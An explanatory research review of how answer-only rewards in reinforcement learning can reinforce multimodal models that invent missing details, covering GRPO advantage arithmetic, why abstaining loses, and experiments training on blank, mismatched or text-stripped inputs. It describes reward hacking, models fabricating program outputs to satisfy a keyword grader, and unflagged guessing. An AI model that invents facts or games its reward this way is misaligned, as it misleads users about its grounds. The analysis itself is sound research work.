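# Hallucination-inductive rewards: how rule-based reinforcement learning can reinforce reasoning built on missing information

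## What the reward checks and what a hallucinated answer is

Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each question, the program scores them, usually by comparing the final answer with an answer key, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use this method to improve models at mathematics, programming and, increasingly, questions about images. Because the score depends on the final answer, a response that reaches the right answer from made-up facts scores as high as one that reaches it by sound reasoning. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls rewards for such made-up reasoning "hallucination-inductive rewards".

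Suppose the text of a geometry problem reads, "Triangle ABC has AB = AC. Find the measure of angle B." The diagram marks angle A as 40 degrees. The base angles are equal, so B measures (180 − 40)/2 = 70 degrees, which is the answer in the key. If a blank image replaces the diagram, the problem no longer has a single answer, since B could be any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. A model may still write that the figure shows a 40-degree angle at A, do the arithmetic correctly and answer 70. The grading program gives this response full marks because its answer matches the key. If the model had invented an angle of 50 degrees, the same correct arithmetic would have given 65 and earned no marks for the answer.

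### What the program inspects

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one, so the same question can get different responses. A trajectory is one complete response, including its reasoning and final answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers inside the model to make trajectories with higher rewards more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which the model produced 16 trajectories for each question. An algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then made each trajectory more likely if its reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below.

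*Tulu 3* (2024) gave the scheme its other name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Earlier methods used a second neural network, the reward model, to estimate how good a response was. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a fixed function that returns a set positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* also avoids neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because large-scale training tends to exploit their flaws. A fixed rule is harder to exploit, but it checks very little of the response.

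The documentation of a working function makes this plain. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards* includes a function named after Geometry3K, a collection of about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams, though NVIDIA lists it as the reward for another task, called MMPR-Tiny. The function takes the correct answer and the model's complete response, plus a weight. It searches the response for the required layout, grades the answer that the model has put in a box, and by default returns

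reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format.

The response with the invented 40 degrees gets a reward of 1.0, while the one that ends in 65 gets 0.1 if it is formatted correctly. The reward function doesn't receive the image or the question, so it can't check the claimed 40 degrees against either.

Other projects weight correctness and format differently. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives each half the weight, while *Audio-R1* (2026), which applies the scheme to questions about sound, makes the format weight adjustable. The correctness term is the same throughout. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) writes it for image questions as R(ŷ, y), a function of only the predicted answer ŷ and the answer key y.

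The format check requires only that tags mark where the reasoning begins and ends. The text between the tags doesn't affect the score. This was a deliberate choice in *DeepSeek-R1*, which bases the reward on final answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". Its developers suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. This freedom allows a model to find an unusual but valid proof, but also to use an angle that was not in its input.

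### Whether a correct guess is a hallucination

The real diagram did mark 40 degrees, so it is debatable whether the response hallucinated. Researchers disagree on this because they define the word differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace its history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Work on automatic summaries counted a passage as hallucinated if the source document did not support it, even if it was true. Later researchers increasingly used the word for false content. The paper's own definition follows this later usage, so a response hallucinates only if it makes a claim that is false in a chosen "reference world". If that world is the original diagram, the invented 40 degrees is not a hallucination, but an invented 50 degrees would be.

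Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, defend the older view and separate hallucination from factual error. In one example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the games took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but has still hallucinated, because the answer contradicts the source it was supposed to use.

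For images, *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) counts a claim as a hallucination if the picture doesn't support it, but allows inferences from what the picture shows. Calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination, but saying that a street is in Paris is not if the Eiffel Tower stands behind it.

The source-based view is better for studying rewards because a check on the final answer already denies reward to most responses that end in a falsehood. That leaves the more interesting cases, where the answer is true but the model had no grounds for it. In this sense, a hallucinated trajectory is one whose reasoning relies on details that neither the input nor valid inference supplies, as in the 40-degree response. The opposite is grounding, which means basing the answer on what the image or another source shows.

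### The parts of the definition

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues deliberately damaged the training inputs, for instance by replacing every image with a blank one. They write that most responses to such inputs fill up with hallucinated content, but that a small subset may still receive positive rewards, which they call hallucination-inductive rewards. A reward fits this definition only if information that the answer depends on is missing, the model answers anyway, and the answer passes the check. Credit for format alone does not count, so the 0.1 that the response ending in 65 received for its tags is not a hallucination-inductive reward.

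Models also answer despite missing information when they are not being trained. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave language models questions that left out what they referred to, so a model had to ask for clarification or silently pick a referent. Of the 471 answers that the models attempted, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the gap. Of the same 471 answers, 52.0% were wrong, so nearly half were right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute the habit to training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer scores zero.

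The definition is tied to damaged inputs because it requires that information be absent. With an intact image, a model can still misread or ignore the diagram, invent the angle and end on 70. The reward function would treat that trajectory the same way, so it is natural to extend the term to it. How often this happens in ordinary training is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues remark in their supplement that ordinary training also rewards many "low-quality but reward-satisfying" trajectories, but their example is responses that describe the picture when they should reason about it, and those descriptions may be accurate.

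### Four ways to be right without the image

A model can answer correctly without the image for at least four reasons: the text was sufficient, the answer is the likely one for such questions, the model has memorized the question, or it guessed correctly by luck. Counting correct answers with the image blanked therefore doesn't by itself show how often hallucination is rewarded.

If the triangle problem had stated in words that angle A measures 40 degrees, a model could have solved it without the diagram. Many published test questions can also be answered without their images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reported this for many of the items it examined, and *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about several images at once, discarded an item about two castle towers because their names, printed in the question, pointed to the answer "stone".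 MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematical problems with diagrams, presents its problems in versions that move information from the text into the picture. When Zhang and colleagues blanked the images, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model without their reinforcement learning fell only from 54.8% to 50.5% on the versions with the fullest text, but from 45.9% to 20.1% on the "vision-intensive" versions.

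An answer may also be likely even when the text doesn't imply it. Nothing in the text of the triangle problem entails 70, but school geometry problems tend to have round answers, and a model trained on thousands of them will not spread its guesses evenly between 0 and 90. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single problem can be unsolvable without its image while a collection of such problems still has regularities in wording, answer ranges and formula templates that a model can learn. Answer options provide further clues. *MedQA-MM* (2026) found that question text and options together made many medical image questions partly solvable with no image. In *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese multiple-choice questions, commercial models still scored 51.5% without the visual evidence, where chance would give 25.9%. *VMMU* attributes the difference to shortcuts that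 human exam-takers use, such as eliminating options, and rules out memorised test items as the explanation.

Memorization does explain some cases elsewhere. A model may have seen the question and its answer in the web text used for pretraining. *LIME* (2024) distinguishes such "seen questions" from those that can be answered from their text alone, but its filter drops every question a text-only model gets right, so it does not separate the two. *MMEvalPro* (2024) likewise lists leaked data alongside unneeded images and educated guesses.

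Luck is what is left, and with multiple-choice questions it is considerable. Ye and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the chance rate c from both accuracies before comparing them:

(accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c).

Without images, a 3-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its normal accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, so it seemed to depend on images about equally little in both. Correcting for blind guessing among the options lowered these figures to 27% and 66%. The correction doesn't remove any accuracy the model gains by favoring common answers.

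A correct answer is most clearly free of hallucination when the question's text contains enough information to solve the problem. A model that reads "angle A measures 40 degrees" in the question and computes 70 has invented nothing, even if the image is blank. It would hallucinate only if it added an unsupported detail, such as a dotted line in the figure, and relied on it. Likely answers and lucky guesses can also be free of hallucination. A response that says the image is blank and offers 70 as a guess makes no false claim, and it receives the same reward of 1.0. If the model instead recalls the number 70 from memory and fabricates an angle to justify it, the reasoning is hallucinated. If it correctly recalls the angle itself, Bang and colleagues would not call this hallucination, because they accept support from the training data, but a definition that allows only the input and valid inference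 would.

Accuracy without an image does not measure how often a model hallucinates. On Geometry3K with all images blanked, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 7.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 9.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model, before any reinforcement learning. On a filtered version of the same dataset, Ye and colleagues measured 9.0% with a gray canvas and 6.8% with no image, compared with 17.5% with the real image. The accuracies without the real image are upper bounds on how often a hallucinated trajectory could have passed in those tests, and the true share may be well below them. They also exclude hallucinations in the roughly nine-tenths of responses that failed, any number of which may have been full of invented angles.

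### Neighbouring problems and three separate claims

Hallucination-inductive rewards are easy to confuse with three other reward defects. A wrong answer key, such as those *ASTERISM* corrected in its source benchmarks, rewards a false answer, whereas here both the key and the answer are right. A spurious reward is unrelated to correctness, as when a program hands out points at random. Reward hacking, first formally defined in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), means raising the score without doing the task that the score stands for. A hallucination-inductive reward is a single reward, and a model can receive one by accident, without any such strategy.

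Whether accidents of this kind add up to something worse depends on three claims that discussions of the subject often conflate. The first is that training rewards unfounded answers. The design of the reward function makes this possible, but one has to read the rewarded trajectories to know how common it is. The second is that these rewards change the model. Testing this requires comparing the model before and after training on them. The third is that the change makes the model invent information more often. This has to be measured directly because, for the reasons already given, a rise or fall in accuracy is poor evidence of it.

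Even in the triangle problem, some of these claims can be true while others are false. In the rewarded trajectory, the model makes up an angle but correctly splits what is left of 180 degrees equally between the base angles. Training makes the whole trajectory more likely. Zhang and colleagues think the model mostly learns the correct geometry, but the reward can't be used to tell whether they are right, because it gives both parts the same credit.

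## Theory: why one lucky answer changes the model

Under GRPO, the effect of a reward of 1.0 depends on the other rewards in the group, and a number called the advantage expresses this. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, the advantage of response i in a group of G responses is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / standard deviation(R_1, …, R_G).

Suppose a model receives the triangle problem with a blank image and writes five responses, the group size that Zhang and colleagues used. In one response, the model invents the 40-degree angle and answers 70. The other four are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a population standard deviation of 0.4. The lucky response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. With the sample standard deviation, the advantages would be +1.79 and −0.45. Adding a format reward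 doesn't change the advantages as long as all five responses have the right tags. For example, with weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format, the lucky response would get a reward of 1.0 and the others 0.1 each, which still gives advantages of +2 and −0.5.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general rule for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of the group's responses is correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. One correct answer among 16 has an advantage of +3.87, while each of four correct answers among five has only +0.5. Correct answers are rare when the image is blank, so the few that occur are strongly reinforced.

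### One push for every token

GRPO then applies the advantage to each token in the response. It divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability when the response was written, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of these products, which makes tokens more likely if their response had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. Clipping limits these changes by removing the incentive to move a ratio further once it has passed a set margin above or below 1. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy from before the reinforcement learning.

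All tokens in a response share one advantage. In the lucky response, "angle A measures 40 degrees" gets +2, and so does the sound step (180 − 40)/2 = 70. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, but that variant needs a neural reward model.

The same push changes some tokens more than others. A language model turns scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, and a push changes a token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the effect is 90 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with a probability of 0.99. Once a model that is good at geometry has written "40 degrees", it will give the correct arithmetic a probability close to 1, but 40 was one of many numbers it could have written. The update may therefore strengthen the invented number more than the valid step.

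### What the lucky response shares with the others

The four wrong responses matter too, because a step that occurs in both right and wrong responses gets pushed in both directions. The group might look like this:

| Invented angle A | Arithmetic | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | correct | 70 | 1 | +2 |
| 50° | correct | 65 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 60° | correct | 60 | 0 | −0.5 |
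| 30° | correct | 75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 40° | forgets to halve | 140 | 0 | −0.5 |

Two responses invent 40 degrees, and their advantages add up to +1.5. Four responses do the arithmetic correctly, and theirs add up to +0.5. All five invent an angle, and the total for that habit is zero, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. This group strengthens one particular made-up number the most and the correct arithmetic a little, and it leaves the habit of making up numbers where it was. (The sums ignore differences in length and wording between responses, so they show a direction and not an exact size.)

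Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove a cleaner version of this for a simplified model that picks one operation from a fixed list at each step and learns only from responses that pass. Whether training strengthens an operation depends on its "task-advantage ratio":

probability of passing if the model picks the operation / probability of passing if it does not.

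Training makes the operation more likely when this value is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. The operation's validity matters only insofar as it changes the chance of passing. If the correct operations have a large enough advantage at each step, training finds the correct procedure, and the number of updates it needs grows with the square of the number of steps. A poor starting model may make so many errors after a correct step that the step gives no advantage, and training can then settle on a wrong procedure.

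Inventing 40 degrees and halving the remainder both raise the chance of answering 70, so training favors both. The invented number that gives the right answer differs from one problem to the next, while the rule about base angles recurs. Over thousands of problems, the pushes toward the rule can therefore add up, while those toward particular numbers largely will not. This gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' view that the model mainly learns the geometry. But training reinforces the rule only where some responses get it wrong. If the fifth response had also halved correctly and ended on another wrong answer, the total push toward correct arithmetic would have been zero, and only the invented number would have distinguished the rewarded response from the others.

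Zhang and colleagues also argue that training prevents excessive hallucination by discouraging the many hallucinated trajectories that fail. But discouraging failures reduces hallucination only if the failures contain more of it than the successes do. In the table, the four failures lose probability because their numbers or arithmetic were wrong, and the response that gains probability also contains hallucination.

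### How often a group contains a lucky answer

If all five responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all five are right. A group teaches the model something about correctness only if it contains both outcomes. When each response has an independent probability p of being right, the chance of this is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Zhang and colleagues' two models had accuracies of 7.6% and 9.7% on blanked geometry problems before training. With these values for p, the formula gives about 33% and 40% for groups of five, and about 72% and 80% for 16 responses per question, as in DeepSeek-R1. A model that answers correctly less than a tenth of the time can therefore still learn from about a third or more of the questions.

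These figures assume that every question has the average success rate. In practice, some questions can be solved from their text, some have an answer that is easy to guess, and many fit neither description. This variation lowers the share of mixed groups, because the formula's curve bends downward everywhere. Suppose 19% of the questions had a success rate of 40% and the rest had none. The average would still be 7.6%, but only about 17% of groups of five would be mixed. In the extreme case, the model always solves 7.6% of the questions and never solves the others, so no group is mixed. The 33% and 40% are therefore upper limits for the given averages at the start of training.

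Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find in their mathematical model of GRPO that training can't start on a question whose initial success rate is zero, since there are no correct answers to amplify. A group of wrong responses can still teach formatting. If one of five wrong responses has broken tags, it gets a reward of 0 and the other four get 0.1, which gives advantages of −2 and +0.5. The four responses then become more likely because of their tags, along with any angles they invented. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward difference of 0.1 count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

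### Why abstaining loses

Suppose one of the four failures had instead said that the image was blank and the angle could not be found. Its final answer doesn't match the key, so its reward is 0 and its advantage is −0.5, the same as for a wrong invention. The advantages of the four responses that invented an angle now add up to +2 − 1.5 = +0.5 instead of zero. Training on this group therefore reinforces inventing an angle over abstaining, which it could not do if every response had invented one.

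However many groups are sampled, an abstention never scores above its group's average. If every guess in the group fails, the abstention scores the same as the guesses and nothing changes. If any guess succeeds, the abstention falls below the average. Even a guess that is right one time in a hundred has an average reward of 0.01, which is more than the 0 for abstaining. Only a different reward can change this, one that rewards abstention or penalizes errors. How confident a model must be before it should answer then depends on the sizes of that reward or penalty.

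The reward here penalizes the lack of an answer, not honesty itself, since an answer of 70 still earns full marks when it is labeled a guess.

### A theorem in favor of correct reasoning

The examples so far might suggest that rewards for final answers do nothing for the quality of reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue the opposite. They call the reasoning in a response correct if it is "logically accurate and complete", and use three probabilities for a given question:

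- c, the probability that the model's reasoning is correct,
- α, the probability of a right answer when the reasoning is correct,
- β, the probability of a right answer when the reasoning is incorrect.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first, called "logical coherence", is that α is greater than β, meaning correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. The second is that the group is large enough for the mean and standard deviation of its rewards to be stable, and that those rewards are not all equal. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the proof uses a simplified GRPO update without clipping or the penalty for drift.

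The proof takes only a few lines. Responses with correct reasoning have an average reward of α, and those with incorrect reasoning have β. The average over the whole group is μ = cα + (1 − c)β. Subtracting μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the average advantages:

correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one, so on average training makes correct reasoning more likely. For example, if a model reasons correctly a quarter of the time, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the average advantage is +0.94 for correct reasoning and −0.31 for incorrect reasoning.

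This is compatible with the lucky response's +2 because the theorem concerns the average over all responses with incorrect reasoning, most of which fail. The few that succeed are still reinforced each time, and the theorem does not limit how long a flawed method with a high success rate can persist. When Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

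The assumption that α exceeds β also requires the written reasoning to affect the answer, and often its effect is small. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the model's answers changed. Reinforcement learning did not generally make the reasoning matter more. The paper attributes this to models being able to solve many of the tasks without writing any reasoning, so their accuracy can improve while their reasoning does not. If a model would give the same answer whatever it wrote beforehand, α and β are close and the pressure toward correct reasoning is weak.

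### What happens when the information is missing

If we consider abstaining the only sound response to the triangle problem with a blank image, correct reasoning never matches the key, so α is 0. Incorrect reasoning sometimes does, so β is above 0. α − β is therefore negative, and both advantages change sign. Suppose the model abstains in 20% of its responses and guesses in the rest, and 10% of the guesses succeed. The average reward is 0.08. Abstentions have an average advantage of −0.29 and guesses have +0.07, so training discourages the sound response.

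This reversal is an inference from the theorem's formula. Wen and colleagues do not state it, but they do concede that logical coherence can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers, and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

Rad and colleagues derived a theorem that predicts the same direction of change by a different argument. It covers graders that make mistakes, and it predicts that bad responses die out if the grader accepts good responses at a higher rate than bad ones, and take over if the reverse is true. If the rates are equal, as with a random reward, it predicts no systematic change. In experiments on Python problems with artificially added grading errors, a 3-billion-parameter language model improved or deteriorated as predicted. If abstentions count as good responses and guesses as bad ones, the theorem predicts that guesses will take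 over under a grader that accepts 10% of guesses and no abstentions.

In their equation, the speed at which bad responses spread also depends on their current share, b, through the factor b²(1 − b)². In the example above, abstentions therefore shrink more than ten times as fast when they make up 20% of responses as when they make up 5%. If a model seldom abstains to begin with, it has few abstentions to lose and they decline slowly, so the reversal does less damage.

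A good objection to the whole argument is that abstaining is not the only sound response. A test-taker who can't see the diagram can still reason that B must be less than 90 degrees, that school problems favor round numbers and that 70 is more likely than 71.3. A guess made this way will succeed more often than a careless one. If such guesses count as correct reasoning, α may exceed β after all, in which case the theorem holds with its original sign. As some evidence for this, Zhang and colleagues report that a small portion of the successful hallucinated trajectories contain correct textual reasoning, though they illustrate it with a single case.

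The reply and the reversal can both be right. If half the guesses in the example are careless and succeed 5% of the time, and the other half are reasoned and succeed 15% of the time, the average reward is still 0.08. The reasoned guesses then have an average advantage of +0.26, the careless ones −0.11 and the abstentions −0.29. Training makes the model better at guessing and less inclined to abstain, so it looks helpful if only accuracy is measured and harmful if only abstention is measured.

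### Ties between honest and invented guesses

A reasoned guess of 70 earns the same reward whether the model admits to guessing or claims to have read the angle off the figure. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyzes what happens when a reward doesn't distinguish between such responses.

Xu splits developers' ideal reward into a part that training includes, such as a correct answer, and a part that it omits, such as valid reasoning. Xu proves that a model can be optimal for the reward it was trained on and still fall short of the ideal one. This can happen if, at some point in a response, the model could take a step that is just as good for the included part and better for the omitted part than what it now does on average. Xu calls such a model a "clever slacker". One example is a model that guesses or recalls an answer first and then writes a plausible justification that played no role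 in finding it.

The proof is correct, but it shows little more than that a model can do badly on whatever its reward doesn't measure. It shows that a model can make up justifications and still be optimal, but not that training favors this, because a model with faithful reasoning and the same accuracy would be just as optimal. Xu describes the made-up justification as the low-effort option, but a reward for the final answer doesn't penalize effort.

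Xu's analysis of ties is more useful here. If two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one better, and the optimal behavior can then jump from one to the other. A small format bonus or length penalty could do this. The penalty for drifting from the reference model also breaks ties in favor of whichever behavior that model already showed. Rad and colleagues find a similar tendency in GRPO without any penalty. Among equally good types of response, the one with the highest initial probability ends up dominating.

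For missing images, both results suggest that the starting model's habits determine whether the trained model admits the gap or guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* found that answers rarely admitted that something was missing. If a model starts training with that habit, the rewards don't push it to change, and the tie-breakers favor guesses that are not presented as guesses. This is a prediction about invented details in the written reasoning.

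### Which reward errors do harm

Not every mistaken reward has much effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compare a "proxy" reward, the one used in training, with the "ground truth" reward that developers actually care about, and work out which differences between the two matter. Their proofs cover a simplified setting with a single question, a finite list of possible responses, a simple formula for the probabilities and exact knowledge of the average reward. They sort the errors by what they do to the ground truth reward:

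- An error is usually benign if the mistaken reward is below the model's initial average, since the response won't attract probability. It is also benign if the response is very unlikely at the start.
- An error can be beneficial if it gives a low reward to a mediocre response that the model would otherwise get stuck on.
- An error can be harmful if a bad response gets a higher reward than the best one. It can also be harmful if a bad response gets a middling reward and starts out more likely than the best one, because the model may then linger on it.

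The claim about getting stuck is their main theorem. Suppose one response deserves a reward of 1 but is rare, another deserves 0.8 and is common, and all the others deserve −1. The common response has a smaller advantage, but the model produces it so much more often that it gains probability faster and crowds out the best one. The rarer the best response is at the start, the longer the model takes to escape, and this delay has no upper limit. Wrongly giving the common response a reward of −1 avoids the delay.

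Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for satisfying either could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it for satisfying both led it to learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. Partial credit for abstaining could cause the same problem, because a model that often abstains might keep abstaining on questions it could have learned to answer.

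How this scheme classifies a hallucination-inductive reward depends on the other possible responses. If the image is blank and abstaining is the best response, a lucky invention gets 1 and abstaining gets 0, which is the first harmful type. If the image is intact, a response that reads the diagram correctly also gets 1, so the two tie, as in the case Xu describes. If lucky inventions are very rare, the error may be benign, although the guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. The proof also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to a lone success in a large group.

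In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a grader that also accepted any response containing a certain keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the models mostly put it at the start and kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy levelled off below what models reached with an accurate grader. When it was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero because the models learned to write a short program and then make up its output. In one example, the program was right and would have printed about 79.64, but the model wrote that it printed −33.05. The grader's initial error rate did not predict which outcome would follow. The "python" training taught models to invent results, although the answers it rewarded were false rather than correct by luck.

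*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found a much milder effect in programming tasks. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems whose official tests, about three per problem, let some wrong programs pass. Of the 2,821 rewarded responses that failed a larger set of tests, about 48% were genuinely wrong programs. But their share did not grow over 400 training steps, and the model had already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training. On new problems, it scored only 0.2 percentage points below a copy trained with the larger test set. Training seems to have kept rewarding mistakes the model already made without teaching it to favor them.

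One plausible reason for the difference is how widely each trick works. The keyword earned a reward on every question, while a wrong program passed only the weak tests of its own problem. Lucky inventions combine a narrow trick with a broad one. Inventing an angle of 40 degrees earns a reward on one triangle problem, but a preference for round, plausible angles slightly raises the chance of a reward on all of them.

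## Experiments that train on blank, mismatched or incomplete inputs

To see what a model learns when invented details happen to lead to correct answers, researchers can train it on problems with necessary information removed, then test it on intact ones. Zhang and colleagues did this with the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of Alibaba models that take both images and text. They used GRPO with five responses per question and went through the training questions 15 times.

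Most runs used Geometry3K, which has about 2,100 training problems and 600 test problems. The others used MMR1-V0, a mix of 7,000 visual mathematics problems that includes charts as well as geometry, or CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. For each dataset, one run used the intact problems and at least one used damaged versions. Blind training is reinforcement learning without a usable image, and a blind gain is the improvement it brings on problems with real images.

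### Three kinds of damage

Zhang and colleagues applied one corruption at a time:

- In blank-image training, an all-zero image of the same size replaces the original. The model receives the text of the triangle problem and a black rectangle.
- In random-image training, a picture from another problem in the dataset takes its place. The triangle problem might come with a circle.
- In text-removal training, a program deletes the given facts and the question from the text. If it can't find them, it deletes the whole problem text and leaves only an instruction to reason step by step. The model would then receive the diagram with its 40-degree mark, but not the fact that AB = AC or the request for angle B.

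They describe all three as forcing the model to hallucinate, and this description is most convincing for blank images. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2021), who introduced Geometry3K in *Inter-GPS*, report that fewer than 1% of its problems can be solved without the diagram. The smaller model's initial accuracy on blanked problems was 7.6%. If that figure refers to the 601 test problems, the model got about 46 right, of which at most six can be worked out from the text. It evidently had to produce the number itself rather than pick from the four options in the original problems, because random picking would score about 25%. The other 40 or so right answers came from guessing, from memory (the problems are from high-school textbooks) or from invented details, so blank-image training does reward answers that the input doesn't support.

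Random images are less clear-cut because the model may correctly read information from the wrong picture. If the substituted diagram happens to mark an angle of 40 degrees and the model uses that value successfully, it was lucky but did not invent anything.

Problems often remain solvable after their text is removed. In one sample problem from *Inter-GPS*, the text is only "Find y. Round to the nearest tenth." The diagram shows a triangle with a side of 32, an angle of 54 degrees and a segment marked y, so it supplies every number and shows what to find. Across the dataset, the annotators recorded 27,213 facts and relations from the diagrams and only 6,293 from the texts. Training without the text is therefore partly ordinary training with images.

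### Scores on intact problems

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on four collections of visual mathematics problems: MathVision (3,040 problems), MathVerse (3,940), MathVista (1,000) and We-Math (1,740). Another language model checked each answer against the key. The averages below weight each collection equally, and the share is each model's gain as a fraction of the gain from intact training on Geometry3K.

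| Training input | 3B average | Gain | Share | 7B average | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.72 | | | 50.89 | | |
| Intact | 44.74 | +5.02 | 100% | 53.52 | +2.63 | 100% |
| Blank image | 42.25 | +2.53 | 50% | 53.15 | +2.26 | 86% |
| Random image | 42.45 | +2.73 | 54% | 54.23 | +3.34 | 127% |
| Text removed | 42.34 | +2.62 | 52% | 53.51 | +2.62 | 100% |

Every model that trained on damaged problems beat its untrained version. In their conference abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that such training can achieve "comparable or even better performance to standard training". The larger model's results fit this claim, but the smaller model gained only about half as much as it did from standard training.

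They also conclude that larger models benefit more from hallucinated trajectories, but the table only partly supports this. Blank-image training added 2.53 points to the smaller model and 2.26 to the larger one. Its gain as a share of the gain from intact training rose from 50% to 86% because intact training helped the larger model only about half as much as the smaller one. Random images were the only corruption that gave the larger model a clearly bigger gain in points.

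The comparison of datasets covers only blank images:

| Training dataset | 3B intact | 3B blank | Share | 7B intact | 7B blank | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | +5.02 | +2.53 | 50% | +2.63 | +2.26 | 86% |
| MMR1-V0 | +8.51 | +7.06 | 83% | +4.42 | +3.90 | 88% |
| CLEVR | +3.52 | +2.52 | 72% | +1.04 | +1.48 | 142% |

For both model sizes, training on MMR1-V0 with blank images worked better than training on Geometry3K with its real images, so the choice of questions mattered more than whether the images were present.

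A CLEVR question might ask how many cubes a scene contains. Without the scene, there is no geometry to practice and hardly anything to reason about, yet the smaller model gained about as much from these questions (2.52 points) as from blanked geometry problems (2.53 points). Learning to solve geometry problems can't explain the CLEVR gain. Both runs may have taught the model something more general, such as how to lay out an answer.

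### One run per result

Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs or error bars, so any estimate of the noise has to come from other work. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that use tools, trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and five responses per question, three times from each of two starting points. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was 1.08 percentage points from one starting point and 0.19 from the other. If the higher figure applied here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The larger model's scores after blank-image and random-image training differ from its score after intact training by 0.37 and 0.71 points, which is too little to show that either is better or worse than intact training.

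Differences in evaluation add to the uncertainty. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, used the same models, training software and judge as Zhang and colleagues, but measured 56.30% rather than 51.40% for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model on MathVista. Zhang and colleagues' blank-trained model scored 56.40%, so its gain on MathVista would almost disappear with the higher baseline. Across all four collections, however, the two baselines for this model are only about 0.3 points apart.

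The smaller model's blind gain is better supported, because Ye and colleagues also found that blind training on Geometry3K recovers about half of the normal gain, and they repeated each run with three random seeds.

The near-tie at 7 billion parameters also depends on the number of responses per question, which Zhang and colleagues vary in a supplementary table. The caption refers to the 3-billion-parameter model, but the rows for five responses match the 7-billion-parameter results exactly, so the table almost certainly describes the larger model.

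| Responses per question | Intact training | Blank-image training | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.52 | 53.15 | 86% |
| 10 | 54.94 | 53.47 | 64% |
| 15 | 55.00 | 53.85 | 72% |

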